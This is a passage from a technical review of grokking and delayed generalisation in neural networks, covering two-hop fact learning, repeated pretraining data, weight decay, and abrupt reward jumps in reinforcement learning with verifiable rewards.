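Wang and colleagues found that the delay between fitting the training data and generalising depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting its training data, so there was no delay. When they held the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the delay, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters, rather than a critical data size.

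This contradicts the earlier theory less than it seems to. In modular addition, one rule covers the whole table, so adding examples increases only the resources needed for memorising. Here, the general solution also has to store facts. If the numbers of single and two-hop facts both double, both solutions need twice the resources and neither gains an advantage over the other. A larger dataset still takes more steps per pass, so the wait for generalisation takes more computing time.

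The ratio is also hard to separate from coverage, the share of possible combinations that appear in training. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts, so there are about 722,000 possible combinations. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38 per cent of them, and a ratio of 18 covers 95 per cent. Power and colleagues had also found that the delay shrank when they trained on a larger share of a table. Varying the number of facts per entity could separate the two explanations.

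### From invented facts to Wikipedia

Real data contain far fewer combinations. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require two or more facts from Wikipedia. The dataset had about 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact. By the rough count above, memorising then takes 1.5 stored items per single fact, while the general solution takes up to 2, so switching would save a network little or no storage.

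They used a language model to write additional facts and questions, which raised the ratio to 8 for one type of question and 6.25 for the other. They then trained a small transformer on the enlarged data far past the fit. The paper's headline accuracy of 95 to 100 per cent applies only to comparison questions. When questions involved facts that the network had seen only in isolation, it scored 96 per cent on comparison questions and 7 per cent on composition questions, the type in the "Imagine" example.

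This is what one would expect from the work on invented facts, since only composition requires a second copy of a fact. The result for comparisons also looks less impressive because a comparison usually has two possible answers, so guessing gets about half the questions right. The reported figures are the best of three runs with different random seeds, and runs of small networks can differ greatly.

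The added questions also imitated the style of the test, so the network had to generalise to new facts but not to new ways of asking about them. Abramov and colleagues found that even false synthetic facts could help, which suggests that the improvement came from practice with the form of the questions rather than from additional knowledge. This method may be useful for training a specialised system on a known type of question, but its success is weak evidence that a general language model would learn to combine facts if developers simply trained it for longer.

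### Is the long wait necessary?

If a network generalises without delay when trained on enough combinations, developers might do better to add data than to keep training. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* Their transformer shared weights between layers so that it could learn to combine isolated facts. They used the same quantities of invented facts as Wang and colleagues (2,000 entities with 20 facts each).

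The training combinations excluded a set of isolated facts. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to find the right bridge entity in its middle layers when tested on the isolated facts, but it often failed to reach the final answer. Its accuracy stabilised only after a million steps. As in modular addition, the network learned part of the solution well before this was visible in its accuracy.

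He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each formerly isolated fact with an ordinary one, both as the first hop and as the second, while keeping the test combinations unseen. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer on the test passed through the right bridge entity, as in the network trained for much longer. When the group later taught both networks 2,000 new facts, the networks were equally good at using those facts in combinations.

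He and colleagues conclude that grokking doesn't give the network a new way of reasoning. They argue that the network learns the two-hop path early, from facts it sees in combinations, and that the long delay is the time it takes to connect the remaining, isolated facts to that path. This is convincing for the isolated facts, which are what they tested. It doesn't overturn the main result of Wang and colleagues, who used a transformer without shared weights and found that accuracy rose late on new combinations of facts the network had already seen combined. He and colleagues state that their findings may not extend to such transformers.

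The added questions also made the test easier. Once a network has practised a fact in both positions, the fact is no longer isolated, and the network only has to generalise to new pairings. Adding questions and training for longer led to the same ability, but the first used more data and the second used more computation. If the extra questions are easy to generate, as with invented facts, there is little reason to train for longer instead. With real knowledge, writing them requires knowing in advance which facts people will want to combine.

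Another experiment by He and colleagues shows why a late rise in accuracy isn't enough to establish cause. They added only questions in which the isolated fact came second. Test accuracy rose late, in a curve that looked like ordinary grokking, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers. They call this "fake grokking". Their method for reading the layers might have missed a bridge entity that the network represented in an unusual form. However, the network also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training, which supports their view that it had learned something narrower.

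Even the networks with the full two-hop path had trouble when the second fact in a combination was new. They found the right bridge entity but not the answer, unless they trained for another long period or received many more examples. They could use a new fact almost immediately if it came first. For example, such a network could learn that Lennon performed a new song and soon give the performer's birthplace, but it could not readily use a new fact about Lennon to answer questions about his songs.

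### A large model and longer multiplication

All of these networks were tiny and learned only from the researchers' own data. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried long training on a large pretrained model, OpenAI's GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, with sizes up to three digits by three and four digits by two. GPT-3 solved held-out problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. The same happened with logic puzzles and with a task that involved choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total.

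To find out whether the model would eventually grok larger problems, the team kept training it on multiplication. They couldn't afford to do this for the other two tasks. One version learned to give the answer directly and trained for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. The other learned to write out its working and trained for 30,000 steps, or 40 passes, which cost $40,000. Both trained far past the point where accuracy on problems of familiar sizes levelled off, but neither improved on larger problems.

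Dziri and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard for the model to form the well-organised representation that grokking seems to require. They also found signs that it lacked a reliable procedure. In a test on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size left out of training, 82.3 per cent of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

This is good evidence that longer training alone does not extend a skill to longer problems. It is weaker evidence about grokking in the strict sense, because the model could already solve new problems of the sizes it had trained on, so there was no delay in generalising for further training to end. Larger multiplications were a different test, closer to the isolated facts on which Wang and colleagues' network failed for 2 million steps. The model also trained for only sixty passes, about a twentieth of what that small network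 needed where it did generalise, although a pretrained model might need more or fewer.

### What happens when pretraining text is repeated

Good text is becoming scarce relative to the computing power available, which gives developers a reason to repeat it in pretraining. If grokking occurred at this scale, the loss on held-out text should rise as the model memorises, then fall again, ideally to a new low.

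Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A few repetitions did almost no harm. A model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the value of repetition as

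D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The fitted constant R* is about 15.4. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.6 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

Under the formula, repetition can't make a model worse, but in some runs it did. When the group trained models on 100 million tokens for different numbers of passes, the loss was higher at 200 passes than at fewer, then lower again at even more. Researchers call this double descent. It is the closest that experiments on fully repeated text have come to a late recovery, but each result came from a separate model with its own learning-rate schedule, so the results don't show one model recovering as it trained. The second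 fall in loss doesn't seem to have reached a new low either, since the best results with 100 million tokens came at around 20 to 60 passes.

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) saw test loss fall, rise and fall again within single runs. Their models had 800 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent of them repeated from a small set of text. The damage was greatest around the time the models had memorised the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorising it took up much of the models' capacity.

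The recovery has another possible explanation. The remaining 10 per cent of the training text, or 10 billion tokens, was new, so the models could keep learning from it after they had memorised the rest. The order of events also differs from grokking. The models' predictions of held-out text improved at first, then got worse, and later recovered, whereas a network that groks does badly on held-out examples from the start.

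In more recent studies, held-out loss rose but did not fall a second time. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model made 100 passes through its text. Its held-out loss was lowest at pass 16 and rose continuously after that, ending well above its level after a single pass. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters was trained on a much smaller corpus, 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. It did best after about five passes, and by pass 32 its loss had risen by 2.7. On average, it then gave the correct next token about one fifteenth of the probability it had given at its best. Replacing some of the training tokens with random ones reduced the rise to 2.0 but did not reverse it.

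The turning point depends on the size of the model. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) puts it at roughly 9 to 14 passes for one model size, and earlier for larger models. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), a model with 511 million parameters did best at about 6 passes, while models with 14 to 59 million showed no clear rise in held-out loss even after 64. The smallest models may lack the capacity to memorise so much text. Diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or correcting many tokens instead of writing from left to right, behave similarly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers 24,000 training runs and concludes that held-out loss eventually rises at every combination of model size and data. A minority of the runs showed double descent, but it appeared as models grew larger rather than as training went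 on.

### Strong weight decay

The theory of small networks suggests a reason for these failures. If weight decay drives the switch from memorising to generalising, the usual setting of 0.1 may be too weak for the switch to happen in time. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, searched for the best weight decay for models trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. For their two largest models, with 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the best value was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. At their learning rate of 0.001, this shortens the decay timescale from 10,000 steps to about 310.

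Strong weight decay helped a lot. With the usual setting, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, even when each trained for its best number of passes. With the tuned settings, loss fell steadily as models grew. But these two models did best after only 8 passes, so their results didn't depend on very long training. Kim and colleagues connect this to theoretical work on simpler models, in which well-chosen regularisation prevents the rise in loss, so no later recovery is needed.

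*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on overfitting itself. In its simplest formula, repetition adds a penalty of P × R × N/U to the loss, where N is the number of parameters, R and U are as before, and P measures how readily a model overfits. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70 per cent. In the paper's more detailed formula, each further pass adds a larger penalty than the last. But neither formula could represent a late recovery, and the runs ended after 16 passes.

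In these experiments, weight decay limits memorising from early on, whereas in a network that groks, it slowly replaces memorised answers after the fit. The difference probably has to do with the data. A complete table of sums follows from one rule, and the two-hop facts follow from the single ones. A model trained on web text learns many of the language's general patterns during the first passes, because they help with almost every sentence. Most of what it could still learn on the hundredth pass is specific to that text, such as names, dates and exact wording, and no general rule would predict such details in an unseen article.

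A few narrow skills might still improve late in training while the average loss gets worse, much as Wang and colleagues' network learned late to combine facts. The experiments on repeated text don't rule this out, because they mostly measured average loss and the longest of the recent ones stopped at 100 passes. Training a small model for 1,100 passes through 200 million tokens would take 220 billion tokens, about a twentieth of what the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 received. Researchers could realistically run that test with strong weight decay and two-hop questions at every checkpoint.

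## Why does reward in reinforcement learning stay flat and then jump?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model learns from a problem only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If every attempt fails, the algorithm has no better answer to reinforce, so the reward stays flat. Once some attempts succeed, each success makes the next more likely, and the reward can climb quickly. This differs from grokking, despite the similar curve, because the model is still failing on its training problems during the flat stretch.

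### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Written as a formula, the score that GRPO gives to answer i in a group of answers to one problem is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) ÷ (s + 0.00001),

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This version comes from Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, the Allen Institute's guide to the software that Sun and colleagues used to train a model on programming puzzles. The small constant only prevents division by zero.

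If all 16 of the model's attempts at a problem fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0. Every score is then 0 ÷ 0.00001 = 0, and the update changes nothing. The same happens when all 16 succeed. Ai2's software skips such groups of attempts to save computing time.

Now suppose one of the 16 attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the successful answer scores about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. If half the attempts succeeded, each success would score only +1. GRPO therefore gives a rare success more weight in the update, but it cannot improve the model until one occurs.

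Sun and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 48 problems, or 768 answers per step. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, that gives about one success every 13 steps, compared with about eight per step at 1 per cent. Suppose each success multiplied the success rate by 1.03, a figure invented for illustration. The model would then need about 440 steps to get from 0.01 to 1 per cent, but only about five more to pass 10 per cent. On a graph, the success rate would look flat and then jump, even though each success multiplied it by the same factor.

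### Puzzles that the model couldn't solve

Sun and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player writes a program that sorts robots by the strip of coloured tape each one carries. The program is built from pullers, which remove the colour at the front of the tape and direct the robot according to that colour, and painters, which add a colour at the end. In a blog post about the work, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare this to a Turing machine (an abstract computer that works on a tape) that can read only on the left and write only on the right.

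The original solutions existed only as images on old websites, and the team invented a new text syntax for the programs. The model can't have seen that syntax in pretraining.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept a robot if its tape contains a given run of colours, such as BRRR (blue, red, red, red). There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. It failed all 12,800 attempts at the test puzzles, 128 at each, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02 per cent, though not necessarily zero.

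In one of its failures, the model proposed a finite-state machine, a program that keeps track of how much of the pattern it has matched. The approach was sound, but the program rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit. It therefore accepted tapes that begin with BRRR but rejected RBRRR, which also contains the pattern. After training, the model's program for the same puzzle went back to an earlier state after a mismatch and kept reading. If the tape ran out, the program looped forever, which counts as a rejection under the rules of the game.

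Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress on HAS. The team therefore began with a warm-up that rewarded the share of tests passed, so GRPO could compare programs even when none was fully correct. If eight programs pass 6 out of 10 tests and another eight pass 7, the better ones score +1 and the worse ones −1.

The warm-up reward levelled off after about 100 steps, while the full-pass rate (the share of programs that pass every test) was still below 0.01 per cent. Partial credit probably has a limit here, because a program that rejects too many robots still passes every test in which rejection is correct.

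Sun and colleagues then switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. The full-pass rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model solved nearly all the test puzzles. The flat stretch covered about 29 passes through the training puzzles and 346,000 programs. It lasted more than a day, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors, and the rise would have been hard to predict from the reward.

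Reward also jumped when Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, was trained on HAS, and when Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on another family of puzzles, REGEX, in which the tape has to match a more complicated pattern. When the team continued training after the REGEX run had converged, the reward collapsed. They recommend stabilising the training or stopping early, but don't establish why the reward collapsed.

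### Attempts to shorten the wait

To make up for rare successes, Sun and colleagues stored the model's successful answers and added up to three of the latest ones to the group whenever the same puzzle came up again. The jump came earlier, but the model then converged more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. They suspect it slowed because the stored answers came from an earlier version of the model and no longer matched what the current model would write.

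When a program failed, they also tried replacing the end of the answer with the failed tests as feedback and letting the model continue. Combined with the stored answers, this also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its wrong solution even when given the failed tests.

Training on easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only with some puzzle families. The team first trained the model on three basic families, such as accepting a tape that starts with a given pattern. They then trained one copy on REGEX and another on COMPR, in which the colours stand for binary digits and the program has to compare numbers. REGEX and COMPR were about equally hard for the language models the team had tested. The copy trained on REGEX went on to master HAS almost completely, while the copy trained on COMPR stayed at a low pass rate on HAS. REGEX and HAS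 both involve matching patterns, so an easier task seems to help when it teaches part of the harder one.

The warm-up also helped on REGEX, where the model already had some success. Starting with 100 steps of partial credit led to faster and steadier learning than rewarding only full passes from the start.

Partial credit failed on a harder family, PREPEND, which requires the program to put given colours at the front of the tape. A painter can add colours only at the end, so the program has to add the new colours there and then move the original ones behind them. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. Partial credit helps only if improving the partial score brings the model closer to a complete solution.

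### How far the new skill transfers

To test transfer, Sun and colleagues used a second set of tasks, BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program that predicts where a ball bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given time. The training set had 1,000 basic problems in each of six families, with features such as a rotating container, gravity or several balls. The starting model could already solve some of these, so the team rewarded only full passes from the beginning. The training score stayed close to zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200. After 300 steps, they tested the model on new problems.

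| Test problems | Full-pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic problems like those in training | 70–85% |
| Easy, the next level up | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Combinations of features trained separately | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly periodic motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model had scored close to zero on the combinations. The team thinks code is unusually easy to combine, because a program can include one module for gravity and another for a moving container. The good result may therefore not extend to mathematics, where earlier work by some of the same researchers found weak transfer to combined skills.

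Sun and colleagues interpret the failure on periodic motion as an inability to invent a new kind of solution. But the ball obeys the same laws of motion in these cases, so a correct general simulator should handle them too. The failure might instead mean that the trained programs were less general than the other results suggest, or that small errors built up over many bounces.

### Is this grokking?

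Like the HAS run, the other runs show abrupt learning. On REGEX, on bouncing balls and with Nemotron-14B, the pass rate that jumps is measured on the training problems themselves. The rise is real, and on HAS it extends to held-out puzzles. But Sun and colleagues don't show that a general solution replaced a memorised one, and the model had no set of correct answers to memorise while it was failing.

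The model had especially little opportunity to memorise problems in the bouncing-ball run. Each step used 48 problems, so one pass through the 6,000 training problems took 125 steps. The jump came near step 200, during the second pass.

Weight decay can't explain the jumps either, because it acts too slowly. Its timescale in steps is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and list no weight decay among their settings. Even a weight decay of 0.1 would give a timescale of 20 million steps and shrink the weights by only about 0.002 per cent over the 450 flat steps.

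Weight decay also acts slowly in other recent GRPO runs. *GPRM* (2026) reports a learning rate of 0.000001 and a weight decay of 0.01, which gives a timescale of 100 million steps. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a learning rate of 0.000005 and a weight decay of 0.1, which gives 2 million steps if the decay works as it does in AdamW. Runs of a few hundred or a few thousand steps are far too short for weight decay to replace one solution with another, as it does in modular addition.

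The HAS curve is also harder to interpret because the researchers changed the reward at the start of the plateau. The jump came 450 steps later, while the reward, the learning rate and the set of puzzles stayed constant, so the change didn't trigger it directly. But the model had trained on partial credit before the plateau, and that training had changed it since it failed 12,800 times.

The score can hide progress, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten counts as a failure. A fiftyfold rise in the full-pass rate, from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent, would also be almost invisible on a linear axis. A logarithmic vertical axis would show whether the reward was really flat over the 450 steps.

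### A theory of the plateau

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves that such plateaus can result from gaps in difficulty between the training problems. In the paper's task, a model has to follow L instructions in order and give the final result. For example, each instruction might rearrange five objects, and the model has to work out their final order. Long problems use the same steps as short ones but give the model more chances to make a mistake.

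The model in the theory is a one-layer transformer that can already carry out any single instruction. It must learn which instruction to attend to at each step, and at first it attends equally to all of them. It receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right, even if it took a wrong path to get there, and 0 otherwise.

Let d be the number of possible states, and let Δ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next state minus the probability it gives to an unrelated wrong one. Under the theory's conditions, the expected reward is approximately

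1/d + (1 − 1/d) × Δᴸ,

and the learning signal is proportional to Δᴸ × (1 − Δ). The first factor is tiny when the model rarely completes all L steps, as in the earlier example of per-step accuracy raised to a power. The second is tiny when the model hardly ever makes a mistake. The table gives the product for two lengths.

| Δ | Signal with 5 steps | Signal with 45 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.00000000000001 |
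| 0.95 | 0.039 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the short problem has a useful signal. By the time the long problem has a comparable signal, the model has almost finished learning the short one. The real difference is larger than the table shows, because attention must select among more instructions in a long problem, which lowers Δ at the same stage of training.

In the theory, the critical horizon is C, a constant that depends on how strongly the pretrained part of the model responds to each instruction. Training on problems of a single length succeeds if they have at most C steps. If they have more than 2C, the model starts with a success rate of about 1/d, which is no better than guessing. Its learning signal also shrinks exponentially as the number of steps, L, grows. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct state after every step, avoids this problem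 and can teach much longer tasks.

Reinforcement learning can get past the barrier if the training set mixes easy and hard problems. Huang and colleagues consider problems whose lengths start at C and grow by a factor of R at each step. Training on short problems teaches the model to attend to the right instruction, which also helps on long ones. They call this an implicit curriculum because the model progresses from easy to hard problems without anyone scheduling the order.

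Let η be the learning rate and L_max the greatest length. The two main theorems concern the wait between the step at which the model reaches 99 per cent success on one length and the step at which it reaches 1 per cent on the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they give:

- If R is large, the wait is about (L_max/η) × d^(C − 1).
- If R is moderate, the wait is at most (L_max/η) × d^((1 − C/(C + R)) × C − 1).

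"Large" means that R grows without limit as d does, and "moderate" means that R is at least 2 and stays below some fixed number. In both cases, once the model solves 1 per cent of the problems of the new length, it reaches 99 per cent within about (L_max/η) times that length. With large gaps, the reward therefore stays flat for a long time and then rises relatively quickly.

If d = 100, C = 6 and R = 2, the power of d is 100⁵, or 10 billion, in the first formula and 100^0.5, or 10, in the second. These numbers show how much a smoother range of difficulty can help, but they don't predict how many steps a real run would take.

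The timing of the training signals explains this. With moderate gaps, the next length begins to produce a useful signal while the model is still improving on the current one, so progress continues almost without a break. The researchers call this a relay. With large gaps, the model nearly masters the current length before the next one becomes learnable. Until then, it can improve using only the weak signal from its few remaining mistakes at the current length. GRPO ignores groups in which every attempt succeeds, so this signal would come only from the occasional group with a failure.

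The model therefore makes hidden progress during the plateau, as did the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Unlike that network, it fails on some of its training problems during the plateau, because the training set includes the longer problems. Huang and colleagues call the jump a grokking-type transition. That reasonably describes the curve, but their theory involves neither memorising nor weight decay.

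The proofs rely on strong simplifications. Only the attention weights change during training, and the number of possible states tends to infinity. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, and the analysis uses average updates, without the noise of sampling a limited number of answers. The instructions must form a finite non-abelian simple group, so their order matters, and wrong paths must rarely lead to the right result. Hard problems differ from easy ones only in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real problems may also require rarer skills, or planning and search. Their theory can't explain why REGEX prepared a model for HAS but COMPR didn't, since REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult.

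### Tests on small and large models

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small model like the one in the proofs, using arithmetic with 96 states. When they trained it on one length at a time, it learned 5-step problems almost perfectly, but the reward for 15 and 45 steps stayed nearly flat. With a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps (R = 3), the model improved on each length in turn, with shorter plateaus. With 5 and 35 steps (R = 7), the reward for 35 steps stayed near zero throughout the run, which supports the predicted plateau but doesn't show the predicted jump. The arithmetic also violated one of the theory's assumptions, because the order of additions doesn't change the result. The researchers argue that this matters little for problems of five or more steps.

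They then trained two Qwen language models to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers. They used GRPO with eight answers per problem and rewarded only exact results. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and every 25 steps they tested the model on 200 held-out problems of each length.

The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero. The larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs and generalised to numbers of up to nine digits. It transferred to longer problems better than GPT-3 did when Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned it on multiplication, although the models and training methods were too different for a direct comparison.

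In the mixtures with small gaps, the smaller model trained on every length from 3 to 9 digits, and the larger model trained on 4, 6 and 10 digits. Accuracy rose first on the shortest numbers, then on each longer length in turn. In the mixtures with large gaps, the smaller model trained on 3, 6 and 9 digits, and the larger model trained on 4, 10 and 18. Accuracy on the next length then went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

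The smaller model got no signal from five-digit multiplication when it trained on nothing else, but could learn it when it also trained on three- and four-digit problems. Developers who see no reward on a hard set of problems could therefore try adding slightly easier ones before concluding that the model is too small.

The experiment matches the theorems less closely than it appears to. Going from three digits to six is a ratio of 2, which counts as moderate in the theory. The gap would be larger if measured by the number of single-digit products in long multiplication, which is about N² for two N-digit numbers and so rises from 9 to 36, but that measure would be chosen after seeing the result. Reward on the longest numbers also stayed at zero throughout, so the experiment can't distinguish a very long plateau from a problem that the model would never learn.

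These runs don't meet the criteria for grokking either. The problems came from random pairs of numbers, and there are 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the model would hardly ever have trained on the same pair twice.

### Does reinforcement learning discover or only sharpen?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do, which they call sharpening. A jump in reward is compatible with both. If a model already succeeds once in ten thousand attempts, training might only make that success common.

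The main evidence for sharpening is that trained models lose their lead over the starting model in pass@k when k is large. Sun and colleagues credit this finding to Yue and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the starting model limits what training can achieve. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for a similar limit.

A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 50 per cent of its attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 26 to 50 per cent, but its average pass@128 has fallen from about 96 to 50 per cent, because the starting model would almost certainly have solved both problems within 128 attempts. The trained model is more useful for a single attempt but less useful when someone can check many answers.

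*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found this pattern in formal theorem proving, where a computer checks every proof. After GRPO training with 32 attempts per problem and one pass through the training set, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT did much better than the original model when given few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. The paper presents this as a fault that a better training method might correct, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning must narrow what a model can do.

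On the other side, Sun and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues trained for much longer than usual. On tasks the starting model did badly at, such as puzzles with letters drawn in a grid, they found gains beyond that model's reach. A sceptic could reply that the source of the new ability is hard to trace because the training data were so varied. DELTA addresses this by using one narrow family of puzzles in an invented syntax.

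The HAS result is strong evidence against the claim that training can only improve what a model can already do within a hundred or so attempts. Training raised pass@128 on held-out puzzles from zero to nearly 100 per cent. Yue and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which the base model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows.

But "discovery" may be too strong a word for what the model learned. Its failed answer for BRRR had already proposed a finite-state machine, which programmers have long used to find patterns in text. Training taught the model to build one correctly in an unfamiliar language. That is a real gain, and perhaps most human learning of programming is similar.

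The result also depended on the warm-up, which gave the model more information than a pass-or-fail reward does. With only the pass-or-fail reward, training made no progress, as the sceptics would expect. The bouncing-ball experiment is closer to ordinary RLVR because it had no warm-up, and the trained model could combine features it had practised separately. However, the near-zero scores before training are average pass rates, so the starting model might still have solved some of the combinations in 128 attempts.

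Newer work is consistent with both outcomes occurring. Huang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) found real gains mainly when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could do. Their own multiplication runs are consistent with this, since the smaller model learned five-digit problems only when there were easier ones to build on. Sun and colleagues also accept that training mostly sharpens existing skills on easier problems. They recommend reporting results separately for problems that the starting model never solves, because an average over a mixed test can hide gains on those problems.

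*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run that stalled after an initial climb. The model had to answer questions by searching for information, and it earned a reward only when its final answer was correct. Its score levelled off around step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, an earlier and smaller agent with 3 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that the model had exhausted the gains from sharpening and the learning signal was running out. A reward for the final answer doesn't show the model when to search again or how to improve a poor query. The explanation is plausible and agrees with the zero-gradient argument, but a single stalled run doesn't show that no new skill was within reach.

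The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to be unable to do something. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so strictly speaking it could write any program. It is more useful to ask how rare a success can be before training fails to find it. For HAS, researchers could draw 768,000 samples from the starting model, the same number as in 1,000 training steps, which would probably detect a success rate as low as one in 250,000. They could repeat this after the warm-up and at intervals along the plateau. If the successful programs at the end of training closely resembled rare ones from the start, that would favour sharpening. If the programs relied on steps that appeared only during training, the case for discovery would be much stronger.

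## Does held-out accuracy keep rising after the training problems are solved?

In one reinforcement-learning experiment, a model trained on a single mathematics problem kept improving on the test set for more than a thousand steps after it had learned to solve that problem. This is the RLVR result that looks most like grokking. But in the best-documented run, most of the improvement came before the model had mastered the problem, and much of it came from learning to finish an answer in the required format.

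### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. They are a different team from the one that trained small networks on two-hop facts. They filled every batch with 128 copies of one problem, sampled eight answers to each copy and trained with GRPO for up to 2,000 steps. They measured generalisation on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and five other mathematics benchmarks.

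Two problems gave especially good results. Training on one of them, a geometry problem, raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent and the average over the six benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same scores, 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

The other problem is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The solution is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, although the answer key lists 12.8.

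In both runs, accuracy on the training problem levelled off near 100 per cent before step 100. The benchmark average then rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalisation. They didn't see it with the 1,209 problems. In that run, the model was still improving on its training set at step 2,000 but hardly improved on the tests after step 1,000.

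Late in training, after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts at the sail problem, the model's reasoning on that problem started to become incoherent. At step 1,860 it mixed the correct calculation with long strings of unrelated words in several languages and scraps of code. The model's answers to the test problems stayed readable, and it scored 74 per cent on MATH500. The reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't penalise nonsense in the reasoning.

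### How close is this to grokking?

The scores at each checkpoint of the sail run show when the improvement happened. The middle column is the share of MATH500 responses that put an answer in the box the scoring program looks for.

| Step | Responses with a boxed answer (%) | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
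| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

About 34 of the 38 points gained in held-out accuracy came in the first 60 steps, while the model was still learning the training problem. This doesn't meet the lag criterion, which requires held-out accuracy to stay low after the model has learned the training problem. The other 4.2 points, or 21 questions, came gradually over 1,800 steps.

A gain that small is hard to separate from noise. With 500 questions and a score near 70 per cent, the standard error is about two points, although comparing checkpoints on the same questions reduces it somewhat. Wang and colleagues also found that storing the untrained model's weights at a different numerical precision raised its score from 36.0 to 39.6.

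The 9.9-point gain in the geometry run is better evidence of a late rise, but three competitions with only 100 questions in total make up half of the six-benchmark average. Steps 1,540 and 2,000 also had the best averages on these same benchmarks out of about a hundred checkpoints saved in each run, so some of the measured gain is probably luck.

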